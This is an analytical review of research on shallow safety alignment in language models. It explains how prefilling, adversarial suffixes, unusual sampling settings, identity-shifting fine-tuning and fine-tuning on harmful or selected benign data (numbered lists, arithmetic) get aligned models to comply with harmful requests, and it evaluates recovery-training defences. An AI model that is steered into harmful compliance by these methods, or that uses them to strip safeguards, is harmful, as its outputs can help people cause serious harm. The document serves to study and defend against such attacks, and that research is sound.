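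The researchers then trained the model to recover. For each harmful instruction, their method tries 32 random insertion points in the refusal and picks the worst one. A point is worse the more probable the harmful continuation is there, compared with the most probable of four short refusal openings. The model then trains to give the full refusal from that point. Half of each batch consists of ordinary instructions with the original model's own answers, to preserve its normal behaviour. They compared this with training on plain refusals and with a version of the Princeton group's recovery training, in which the refusal always follows the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. These are the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B, with harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens:

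| Extra training | Inside a refusal, 25 | Inside a refusal, 100 | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Refusals after a harmful start | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Refusals after the worst insertion | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

The researchers say that training on harmful starts "transfers poorly" to insertions. That seems harsh, since it cut the rate from 76.6% to 18.4% without any insertion examples in training. Each method does best, or close to it, against the attack it trains on. On Gemma-2-9B, insertion training did worse than start-only training against harmful starts, at 13.8% versus 7.1% for 25 tokens and 29.2% versus 22.6% for 100.

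The scoring somewhat overstates how well all the trained models perform. The researchers judged success by searching the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, and these models had just trained on answers full of those phrases. The paper also reports no scores for general ability or for wrongly refusing harmless requests.

Insertion training also helped against several attacks on the prompt. On 200 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the success rate of adversarial suffixes fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. The success rates of two methods in which another language model rewrites the request fell from 7.5% and 5.5% to 1%. However, the comparison was with the original Llama-2, so it doesn't show whether the insertions were needed or any extra recovery training would have had the same effect.

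### Gradients that fade with position

Bach and colleagues had proposed a different cause in November 2025. They argue that in any model that predicts text one token at a time, gradients weaken at later positions, so safety training changes the early tokens but doesn't finish changing the later ones. They call this *incomplete learning* and give two reasons for the weaker gradients. A later token depends on a longer context, which dilutes its gradient. An early token also influences every prediction after it, so computations at early positions receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while those at the last position receive gradients from only one.

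Neither reason is very convincing. These models are all transformers, which pass every token through the same number of layers and use the same weights at every position, so there is no separate set of late weights that training could leave unchanged. And if gradients faded with position in general, a base model could hardly have learned to predict the later parts of long documents. Bach and colleagues define a suitable measure, the size of the gradient of $\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ at each position $t$, but they infer the decline from the structure of the loss and the model and don't show it with measurements.

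Their fix works better than their diagnosis. It trains the model to do without the tokens that the base model favours, rather than lowering those tokens' scores while the model writes. In harmful contexts, training penalises the logits of the 100 tokens that the base model favours most over the aligned one. It also teaches the model to match a teacher whose logits are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates whatever alignment changed. For 384 AdvBench requests, human judges scored answers that began with compliant words. The share of harmful answers fell from 23.0% to 0.5% for Llama-2-7B, from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen-3-8B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within a point of the originals.

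On Llama-2-7B, the Princeton group's data augmentation gave 0.8% on the same test, practically the same as 0.5%. The augmentation also trains on harmful contexts that ordinary safety training never includes, so it would work if those contexts were simply missing from the data. Its success is therefore not particular evidence for fading gradients.

### Is the objective at fault?

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, blames the goal of training itself. The usual goal is to minimise

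$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{base}})$$

where $\text{Harm}(y)$ scores a finished answer from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts against drifting from the base model. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

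A position contributes to the gradient only to the extent that the choice of token there changes the expected harm. If the first $k$ tokens already determine how harmful the answer will be, every later position contributes exactly zero. Young calls $k$ the *harm horizon*. Otherwise, the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of its *harm information*, the average variance in expected harm due to the token there. In the toy model, harm information is 0.206 at the first token and 0.007 in the continuation, so the first token accounts for 97% of the total. When $\lambda$ is small, the divergence from the base model at each position is at most proportional to its harm information, which matches the falling curve that the Princeton group measured.

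Young concludes from this that shallow alignment is optimal under the standard objective and that better optimization can't deepen it. That holds only with a true harm horizon, which a language model doesn't have. It gives every token some probability, so an answer that opens with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal, and a sensible judge would score that answer as less harmful. Without a horizon, the exact minimum of the objective is the base model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}(y)}$ and then rescaled to add up to one. With $\lambda = 7$, the optimal toy model opens with "Sure" 2.5% of the time and then gives a harmful answer in only 8% of those cases, down from 99%. The optimum is therefore deep, but gradient descent is slow to reach it because the model rarely opens with "Sure", and the last change needed is in what follows that opening.

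Young's remedy is a penalty for failing to switch to recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", after harmful openings drawn from a separate collection. Past the harm horizon, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovering at each position. Adding 5 would raise a 1% chance of recovery to 60%. Much of the effect comes from the collection of harmful openings, which trains the model on text it would almost never sample itself, although Young presents the remedy as a new objective.

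### Which cause?

The accounts partly explain different things. Autoregressive consistency explains why the later words of a refusal change little in supervised fine-tuning, since the base model would have written something like them anyway. It doesn't directly explain why the model remains likely to continue a harmful answer, and the Princeton group's curve measures that likelihood. Supervised training on refusals contains no harmful answers, so even a large gradient on the last words of a refusal wouldn't necessarily teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer.

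The best evidence is in the table above. All three versions of Llama-2 trained on the same 256 instructions, with the same kind of loss and the same number of passes, but they differed in the text before the refusal and, for the insertion method, in how that text was chosen. Placing the refusal after 50 harmful tokens cut the success rate of 25-token harmful starts from 75.3% to 3.8%. This could not have happened if gradients at late positions were inherently too weak to change the model. The main cause is therefore probably that the training data lacks harmful openings, whether that data is written examples or the model's own samples. Text generation makes the problem worse, because once a model has started a harmful answer, it assigns high probability to each next step of it.

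The objective is harder to rule out as a cause, since the table covers only supervised fine-tuning. A direct test would run reinforcement learning with the reward unchanged, but start some of the model's answers with harmful text that someone else wrote. If the model then learned to recover, the standard reward would be sufficient and the sampling would be the cause. If it didn't, that would support Young's case for a new penalty. The curriculum study mentioned earlier is already some evidence that standard preference training can affect later tokens, because the effect of its staged version extended further into the answer.

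Researchers could test whether training barely changes the late tokens because the base model already predicts them. They could train one copy of a base model on stock refusals and another on refusals whose later sentences have low probability under the base model, then compare how much each copy changed at late positions. If predictability is the reason, the unlikely refusals should change the late positions much more. They should still do little to help the model recover from harmful openings, unless the effect of training spreads through the shared weights. Researchers could also measure the gradient at each position during real safety training. Qi and colleagues measured it only while fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful answers, and found the largest gradients at the first few tokens.

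## How does this explain prefilling, suffix, sampling and fine-tuning attacks?

If safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, an attacker only has to get the model past them. The chance of a harmful answer to a request $x$ splits into two parts, where $o$ stands for any opening of a few tokens:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid x)\;P(\text{harm}\mid x,o)$$

Safety training has made a shallowly aligned model unlikely to open its answer harmfully. If it does open that way, though, the rest of the answer is still likely to turn out harmful.

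Qi and colleagues argue that all four attacks exploit shallow safety alignment. In prefilling, the attacker chooses the opening of the model's response. Adversarial suffixes and unusual sampling settings make a compliant opening more likely. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can permanently raise both the chance of a compliant opening and the chance of a harmful continuation. Qi and colleagues measured the link to shallow alignment for prefilling and fine-tuning, but only argued that it exists for suffixes and sampling.

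### Prefilling

With the first $k$ tokens fixed as $y_{\le k}$, the model samples the rest of the answer:

$$\hat{y} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le k})$$

Because a prefilling attack fixes the opening, its success rate directly measures the second factor. Qi and colleagues took the opening tokens from the prepared answers in Harmful HEx-PHI. With nothing prefilled, aligned Llama-2-7B gave no harmful answers. It gave harmful answers to 42.1% of the requests with 5 tokens prefilled, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20, and 57.0% with 40.

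About three quarters of the rise comes from the first five tokens, as one would expect if safety training acts mostly there. But the curve flattens well short of 100%, and even after 40 harmful tokens, the model failed to give an answer with the top harm score for 43% of the requests. Some of that may be because safety training still works at that depth, and some is probably because the scoring is strict or because a small model can't write a good answer to every request. The base model, which had no safety training, reached only 68.6% without prefilling. Giving the base model the same 40 tokens would help to separate these causes, because any gap between the two models would then come from training that still had an effect after the opening.

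### Who can still prefill an answer

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it decides whether users may write the start of an answer, which is called prefilling. In June 2024 Qi and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic offered this feature for its Claude models and that attackers could exploit it. A year later, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for developers, still recommended prefilling to skip preambles, enforce formats such as JSON and keep Claude in character during role play.

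Anthropic began dropping support for prefilling in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, does not support it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. In the model's system card, a report on its safety tests, Anthropic called prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, return an error when a request contains a prefilled answer. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 do the same, according to Anthropic's *migration guides* for those models. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can also return this error, and Anthropic warns developers that code written for Haiku 4.5 may break as a result. Other companies may have different policies.

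The new rule limits what users can send but doesn't change the model, so it isn't evidence that Opus 4.6 would recover from a harmful opening if someone could supply one. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.6 remains vulnerable, though less than other models, to a related trick in which a user presents a falsified conversation where the model has already cooperated. Because the model still writes its own opening, this trick is more like an adversarial suffix than ordinary prefilling. The false history and the suffix both change the text before the answer and make compliance more likely.

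No such rule can protect an open-weight model, because the attacker runs the program that picks the tokens. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers with 23 kinds of prefilled text. Its main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two other models judged each answer without seeing the prefilled text, and an attack counted as successful only if both found that the answer would seriously help someone who meant harm.

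For most of the large recent models, the most effective kind of prefilled text succeeded on 74% (GLM-4.7) to more than 90% (Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, among others) of requests. When an attacker could try all 23 kinds, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model, and the most robust, Qwen3-Next Thinking, had a rate of 75%. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in one family, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, they were less safe.

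These figures are much higher than the 42% to 57% for Llama-2, but the two studies count successes differently. Struppek and colleagues tried five versions of each kind of prefilled text and counted a success if any of them worked. If every version had the same independent chance on every request, a 74% rate would require only a 24% chance per attempt, and a 90% rate would require 37%. They also picked the best of the 23 kinds after seeing the results. The study therefore shows that two years of further development had not removed the weakness, but not that newer models are easier to prefill than Llama-2 was. Most of the large models refused far more often in a control condition that allowed the same number of attempts without prefilling.

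### Adversarial suffixes

The best-known suffix attack is GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It automatically searches for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening, such as "Sure, here is", highly likely, rather than targeting the harmful answer itself. Researchers chose this target because it is easy to optimise. It's also much the same for every request, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the harmful answer would contain.

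Qi and colleagues reason that a target as short as "Sure, here is" can work only because alignment is shallow. If a model often returned to refusing after those words, making them likely would help an attacker little. It evidently helps a good deal, since GCG succeeded on 36.5% of HEx-PHI requests and 65.6% of AdvBench requests against aligned Llama-2-7B.

This is a sensible argument, but it leaves out that the suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes the whole answer, so it can affect the fiftieth token as well as the first. If the suffix worked only by producing a compliant opening, it should not succeed more often than prefilling that opening. The HEx-PHI results fit this, since GCG's 36.5% success rate is below the 42.1% for five prefilled tokens. The AdvBench results don't clearly fit. In Bach and colleagues' test, Llama-2-7B's answers that began with compliant words were harmful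 only 23.0% of the time, far below GCG's 65.6%. The two studies used different judges and probably different openings, so this is only a hint that suffixes do more than change the first few tokens.

Researchers could test this directly by letting the model write its opening with the suffix in place, then removing the suffix and letting the model finish the answer. If the share of harmful answers stayed the same, the opening would explain the attack. If it fell sharply, the suffix would also be changing the later tokens. Recovery training roughly halved GCG's success on HEx-PHI, which suggests the opening matters a lot but doesn't show that it explains the whole attack.

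### Unusual sampling settings

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and others at Princeton published the sampling attack, which leaves the request unchanged. Qi and colleagues measured its success rate against aligned Llama-2-7B at 54.9% on HEx-PHI and 84.3% on MaliciousInstruct, the test set from Huang's paper.

Ordinary safety tests can miss the weakness. Qi and colleagues usually set top-p to 60%, which means a token with a probability of 0.6 or more is always chosen. A model that gives its refusal opening a probability of 0.65 will therefore use it every time, and its harmfulness rate may be zero even though other openings have a combined probability of 0.35. Removing the cut-off makes those openings possible again.

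Raising the temperature has a similar effect. At temperature $T$, the program draws each token with a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is the model's original probability. Suppose a refusal opening has a probability of 99% and a compliant one has 1%. At a temperature of 2, the compliant opening's probability rises to 9.1%. If 42% of the answers with that opening turn out harmful, as with five prefilled tokens, each attempt has a 3.8% chance of producing a harmful answer. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%, compared with 19% at a temperature of 1.

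If the model instead recovered from most bad openings, so that only 3% of them led to a harmful answer, the chance of getting a harmful answer in 50 attempts at the higher temperature would fall from 86% to 13%. The model would still open badly just as often. Deeper alignment would thus protect a model against bad openings that arise by chance as well as those an attacker prefills.

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the 42%, and Qi and colleagues give no measurement of their own to support the argument. Sampling settings also apply to every token, so a high temperature could lead a model that began by refusing to comply partway through. Sorting the successful answers by their first words would show whether this happens. If nearly all of them opened without a refusal, the first-token explanation would hold.

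Repeating a request can still get harmful answers from some newer models, even without unusual settings. In their control condition, Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times with no prefilling, mostly at the models' default settings. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. If all requests were equally hard, a 1.5% chance per attempt would produce that figure, and testing each request only once would make the model look very safe.

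Anthropic also rejects requests to Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 that set temperature, top-p or top-k (which limits the draw to the $k$ most probable tokens) to anything but the default. It gives no safety reason for this in the release notes, so the restriction may not be a response to sampling attacks, though it does make them harder.

### Fine-tuning on harmful examples

Qi and colleagues tracked one fine-tuning attack step by step. They trained aligned Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, in batches of 64, so two gradient steps covered the data about once. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Running the attack to the end raised the rate only to 88.9%.

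They then plotted three quantities against token position:

- The loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, averaged over the 100 training pairs. It is much higher for the first few tokens, because the aligned model considers a harmful opening very unlikely.
- The size of the gradient that each token's loss produces, $\lVert\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\rVert_2$. It is also much larger for the first few tokens.
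- The KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original aligned model, measured over the fine-tuned model's own answers to the HEx-PHI instructions. After a few steps it is large at the first tokens and much smaller later.

The KL plot is more reliable than the curve comparing aligned models with base models. For the KL plot, the fine-tuned model wrote the answers itself, so the per-token values do add up to the total change, and the early peak shows which tokens changed most.

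Part of the pattern arises because training pushes hardest on the target tokens that a model rates least likely. The derivative of the loss with respect to a target token's logit is $p-1$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. A harmful opening token with a probability of 0.001 gets a push of 0.999, while a later token with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1. Safety training makes harmful openings improbable, so fine-tuning on them pushes hard to bring them back. This helps explain how a handful of fine-tuning steps can undo safety training that used thousands of examples or more.

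The push can't exceed 1, though, so this is probably not the whole reason. In the study of autoregressive consistency, the later tokens of harmful answers had an average probability of about 0.5 under base models. If an aligned model gives them similar probabilities, they still get half the maximum push. Another reason may be that the training examples agree at the start and differ later. All 100 answers push the model from refusing to complying, in much the same words, so their gradients add up. Later in the answers, examples about fraud and malware push the weights in different directions and partly cancel out. The average of 64 equal pushes in unrelated directions is only about an eighth as large as a single push. The plots show the size of the gradients but not their direction, so they can't confirm this.

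Fine-tuning seems to change more than the first few tokens. If it changed only those, the fine-tuned model should behave roughly like the aligned model after a harmful start. But the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 87.9% of requests, while the aligned model reached only 57.0% even with 40 tokens prefilled. The fine-tuned model's own opening may suit it better than text written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the 31-point gap is large enough that six steps of fine-tuning probably also made the model more willing to continue a harmful answer. The KL curve is lower at later tokens, but a small change at each of several hundred tokens can have a large effect.

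A different attack, called identity shifting, provides evidence for the first-token explanation. It trains a model to describe itself as an absolutely obedient agent and to begin every answer agreeably. On Llama-2-7B, this raised the attack success rate from 0% to 79.5%, compared with 88.9% for training on harmful answers. Some of that increase may come from the new persona, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the agreeable opening.

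### What a single explanation adds

Attackers knew before 2024 that a model is more likely to comply if its response opens agreeably. Qi and colleagues describe this part of their work as a "unified review" and credit several groups with exploiting the effect earlier, including Alexander Wei and colleagues and Zou and colleagues in 2023. They claim as their own the concept that connects the attacks and its use in designing fixes. The prefilling curve and the token-by-token analysis of fine-tuning are new measurements of attacks that they or others had already published.

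In the June 2024 version of the paper, Qi and colleagues wrote that shallow alignment "may be a source of many safety vulnerabilities" and was "likely" a driver of fine-tuning attacks. The 2025 version drops both qualifications, although the prefilling result and the step-by-step fine-tuning figures are the same. The earlier wording fits the evidence better for suffix and sampling attacks.

The explanation leads to predictions that a list of the attacks alone would not. If prefilling, suffix and sampling attacks all depend on what the model does after the opening of its response, then training it to recover from harmful openings should also help against suffixes and unusual sampling, even though the training data contain neither. Qi and colleagues found that it did, and that limiting changes to the model's predictions for the first few tokens during fine-tuning preserved much of its safety.

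This also means a model can refuse very reliably and still be vulnerable to prefilling, because the two depend on different factors in the equation. In Struppek and colleagues' study, Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the models that most often refused the repeated plain requests, but the most effective kind of prefilled text worked on more than 90% of requests.

Shallow alignment explains fine-tuning attacks least well. If shallowness were the whole cause, a more deeply aligned model should resist these attacks, but Qi and colleagues found that recovery training gave only slightly better protection and left the model vulnerable to harmful data. An attacker who can change the weights can also change how the model behaves on later tokens. Shallow alignment may therefore explain why six fine-tuning steps are enough to undo safety training, while deeper alignment would only slow the attack. Counting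 the steps needed to undo each kind of training, with the same data and learning rate, would show how much slower it becomes.

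## Which harmless training examples weaken a model's safety?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data are harmless, as the 2023 paper found with the Alpaca instructions. Luxi He and colleagues asked whether a small part of such data causes most of the safety loss and, if so, what kind of examples it contains. They ranked harmless examples by how closely they resembled known harmful ones, fine-tuned a model on the top 100, and measured how often it still refused harmful requests.

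The harmless examples came from Alpaca and from Dolly, a similar collection from the company Databricks. Keyword searches first removed malicious requests and answers written to teach refusal. The remaining examples do seem harmless. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard, a Meta model that flags harmful content, on the top 100 from Alpaca, and it flagged none. The selected examples include tips for saving money and a request to name three planets.

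### Ranking by representation and by gradient

The representation method compares training examples by their hidden states, the long lists of numbers a language model computes for each token and uses to predict what comes next. He and colleagues represented each example by the final hidden state at the last token of its answer. They measured the similarity of two examples by the cosine of the angle between their hidden states, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They then picked the harmless examples most similar to the harmful ones, on the hypothesis that examples with similar hidden states also change a model in similar ways.

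The gradient method estimates the change itself. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss on an example $z$ (a request and its answer) when the model has weights $\theta$. One step of gradient descent on $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the weights to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

Now let $z'$ be a harmful request with a harmful answer. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives the new loss on $z'$:

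$$\ell(z';\theta') \approx \ell(z';\theta) + \nabla\ell(z';\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$$

Substituting the step into this and rearranging gives

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta)$$

The left side is the fall in the loss on the harmful answer, and a lower loss means the answer is more probable. Training on a harmless example therefore makes a harmful answer more likely when the two gradients point in similar directions, even if the texts seem unrelated to a human reader.

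He and colleagues made three practical changes to this score. They computed each gradient over only the first ten tokens of the answer, which gave a more informative ranking. They scaled the gradients, because otherwise the ranking favoured short answers. They averaged the gradients of ten harmful examples, all about illegal activities, into a single *anchor*, because a gradient for this model has about seven billion entries and comparing every harmless example with every harmful one would have taken too much compute.

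With this anchor alone, the ranking failed. The 100 highest-ranked Alpaca examples led to an attack success rate of 46.6%, and the 100 lowest-ranked, which should have been the safest, led to 53.1%. On Dolly the ranking was almost upside down, with 4.9% for the highest and 47.9% for the lowest. He and colleagues therefore added a second anchor, the average gradient for the same ten requests paired with safe answers, and subtracted the similarity to it:

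$$S(z) = g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $g$ is a gradient. Because the loss is a negative log-probability, if we ignore the scaling, the score times the learning rate estimates how much one training step on $z$ raises the log of the ratio of the harmful answer's probability to the safe answer's.

An invented model with only two weights shows why the second anchor matters. Let the harmful anchor be (0.6, 0.8) and the safe anchor (−0.6, 0.8). The second number stands for whatever harmful answers and refusals share, such as fluent English, and the first for what separates them. Three harmless examples then score as follows:

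| Harmless example | Gradient | Similarity to harmful anchor | Similarity to safe anchor | Score with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered list | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.28 | −1.00 | 0.72 |
| Essay | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Apology | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

Ranking the examples by the harmful anchor alone puts the essay first and the numbered list last, while using both anchors puts the list first. With a learning rate of 0.1, a training step on the list raises the loss on the harmful answer by 0.028, which makes that answer slightly less likely. But the step also raises the loss on the refusal by 0.1, so the harmful answer becomes about 7% more likely relative to the refusal. Something like this may explain why the lowest-ranked examples did so much damage in the first attempt. He and colleagues say only that they suspect factors the single anchor doesn't capture.

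With both anchors, the highest-ranked Alpaca examples led to a 66.5% success rate and the lowest-ranked to 3.8%. For Dolly the figures were 53.3% and 17.5%.

### What 100 examples did

He and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of aligned Llama-2-7B on each set of 100 examples, in batches of 20 for five passes, which comes to only 25 gradient steps. They then gave the model the 520 AdvBench requests, on which the original model had a success rate of zero. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The table gives the average attack success rate and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation across the five runs:

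| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% ± 8.6 | 8.2% ± 5.0 |
| 100 selected by representation | 71.0% ± 2.0 | 31.8% ± 6.0 |
| 100 selected by gradient | 66.5% ± 5.5 | 53.3% ± 17.4 |
| Whole collection, one pass | 34.6% ± 9.2 | 44.8% ± 8.2 |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the harmless Alpaca examples chosen by representation did slightly more damage. This difference comes from how GPT-3.5 scored the answers. A keyword search for refusals put all three Alpaca and harmful-data results at about 95%, so the models had stopped refusing almost equally often. GPT-3.5's rubric marks down vague answers, and a model trained on numbered lists may write answers that look more complete.

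Some results vary widely between runs. For the gradient selection on Dolly, about a third of runs would fall outside the range from 36% to 71% if the results followed a normal distribution. For Alpaca, the gap between selected and random examples is too large to be due to chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also reports inconsistent safety results after fine-tuning, which is a good reason to distrust any single run.

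The researchers next took the Alpaca examples that they had ranked with Llama-2-7B and used them to fine-tune other models:

| Model | Random | Selected by representation | Selected by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 28.8% ± 8.5 | 71.8% ± 3.6 | 61.8% ± 4.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.9% ± 3.4 | 57.0% ± 9.5 | 43.3% ± 11.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 34.2% ± 8.0 | 49.3% ± 5.1 | 48.8% ± 7.5 |

The selection transfers to other models, but less well to those that differ more from the one used to rank the examples. Selecting by representation added 58 points over random examples for Llama-2-7B, 43 for the larger Llama-2 model, 31 for Llama-3 and 15 for Gemma, which comes from a different company. The Gemma run used a lower learning rate, which may explain part of the drop. The Princeton group later reused these examples to test a safeguard.

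### Lists and arithmetic

He and colleagues found that many of the selected examples involved lists or arithmetic. All of the top Alpaca examples chosen by representation had list answers. The gradient method chose a more varied set. With anchors about illegal activities, 45 of its top 100 Alpaca examples asked for a list, and with hate-speech anchors, 32 were arithmetic or unit conversions. About half of the top Dolly answers started as a list.

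To test whether the format itself weakened safety, they ignored the ranking and drew 100 random Alpaca examples whose instructions asked for a list, and another 100 that asked for a calculation. Training on the list examples gave a success rate of 39.4%, and training on the calculation examples gave 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random examples of all kinds.

In the cleanest test, the researchers took 100 random examples, kept the questions, and rewrote the answers as lists. Sometimes this meant only putting "1." in front of an essay about voting, or numbering the members of the United Nations in the middle of a sentence. The success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.4. The subject matter was unchanged, so the format must have caused the increase.

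These clumsy lists did more damage than the real ones, at 55.5% against 39.4%. Many real list answers in Alpaca are words separated by commas, such as a string of adjectives for "brave", and don't begin with a number. The number at the start may therefore matter more than the list. One could test this by adding "1." to the start of some answers and numbering every item except the first in others.

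This explanation fits math problems less well, since their answers open in many different ways. He and colleagues tested GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Training on 100 random problems gave an attack success rate of 41.0%, with a wide spread of 17.5 points. Training on the 100 ranked highest by gradient gave 53.4%, and training on the 100 ranked lowest gave 19.4%, with a spread of 16.0 points.

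The low figure suggests that a company could use the score as a filter, fine-tuning a model on the examples least similar to the harmful anchor to keep more of its safety. He and colleagues report that this reduces accuracy only slightly, from 21.0% with the random set to 19.2% with the lowest-ranked set on 500 test problems. However, the model already scored 18.4% before fine-tuning, so the random examples taught it to solve about 13 more problems and the low-ranked ones about 4 more. The filter may have removed most of the benefit along with most of the harm, but the gains are too small to tell. A convincing test would use enough data for the model to become clearly better at mathematics.

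### How much depends on the set-up

The representation method also failed in the GSM8K experiments. The 100 examples it ranked closest to the harmful ones gave 18.3%, while the 100 it ranked furthest gave 47.3%, so filtering with it would have kept the more damaging examples. He and colleagues were not very surprised, since similarity between hidden states doesn't show how training will change the weights. They recommend the gradient method because it is more stable, although it takes far more computation.

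The gradient method has its own weakness, because it depends entirely on ten harmful examples. The paper describes ten as enough, and in its appendix, using five cut the success rate of the top-ranked set from 54.8% to 17.1%. With ten hate-speech examples in place of the ten about illegal activities, the top-ranked set gave 40.2% and the lowest-ranked 11.1%. The ranking still held, but the effect was weaker and the spread wider. He and colleagues suggest that examples from one category work better because an average over many kinds of harm is noisy. That seems reasonable, but anyone who wants to build a filter still has to guess which category to use.

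The cosine similarities with the harmful gradients are tiny, at 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K problems and an average of about −0.04 for random examples. Yet random GSM8K problems weakened safety about as much as lists did, so the sign of the similarity seems to be more informative than its size.

A larger doubt is whether mathematics examples in themselves weaken safety. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same aligned Llama-2-7B on GSM8K for three passes over the data and found a success rate of only 3.3%, while He and colleagues found 41.0% after training on 100 problems. Qi and colleagues' model also learned far more, with accuracy rising from 25.5% to 41.7%. The two groups used different test requests and judges, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. Training settings probably matter more. Qi and colleagues used batches of 64 and a learning rate less than half that of He and colleagues.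 He and colleagues also found that their top-ranked GSM8K examples did much less damage in batches of 50 than in batches of 10 or 20.

Other papers also find that training on mathematics can weaken safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on Llama-2 and Mistral models succeeded more often after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and also after fine-tuning on code and on SST2, a collection of sentences for judging sentiment. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after GSM8K training, though a smaller one than after training on harmful data. The 41% figure, however, comes from a particular way of training on a few examples and does not measure the general effect of teaching a model arithmetic.

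### The first tokens of a harmless answer

If safety depends mainly on how an answer opens, harmless data should weaken it most when they change the opening. He and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation of their results, that the selected data may shift the model from opening with an apology to opening with the first step of a list. Their ranking already relies on the opening, since it uses only the first ten tokens. When they used the first five instead, the top-ranked set still gave 44.8%, compared with 54.8% for ten.

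In an appendix to the first-tokens paper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned aligned Llama-2-7B on two harmless datasets: Samsum, which teaches a model to summarise chats, and SQL Create Context, which teaches it to turn questions into database queries. As in the fine-tuning attack with harmful examples, the gradients were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

Qi and colleagues suggest that Samsum and SQL Create Context weaken safety because their answers lack a polite opening. Alignment training makes a model very confident that an answer to an ordinary request will open with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in these datasets start directly with the summary or the query. The model gives such openings a very low probability, so training on them makes large changes to the model, which may also disturb the openings it uses for refusals.

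The timing of the damage fits shallow alignment better than gradual forgetting. Ten gradient steps on SQL Create Context raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 13.6%, and after more than 600 steps it was 14.9%. On Samsum it reached 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% by the end of training. So 86% to 90% of the increase came in the first ten steps, when the gradients on the opening tokens were largest.

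Qi and colleagues also repeated the ordinary fine-tuning with warm-up, a common technique that raises the learning rate gradually, in this case over the first ten steps. The attack success rate dropped from 23.4% to 3.8% after Samsum training and from 15.4% to 3.3% after SQL training, and the models learned their new tasks just as well. Much of the damage in these two cases was therefore avoidable and came from large early steps. But warm-up shrinks the steps at every token position, so this doesn't prove that the opening tokens were responsible.

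Very short answers provide more direct evidence. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, grouped harmless examples by length and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each group. Answers of fewer than four tokens, which consist only of first tokens, did exceptional damage to safety. The paper cites shallow alignment as the reason. The practical harm was limited because the models also learned to reply in a word or two. This test covered only one category of HEx-PHI.

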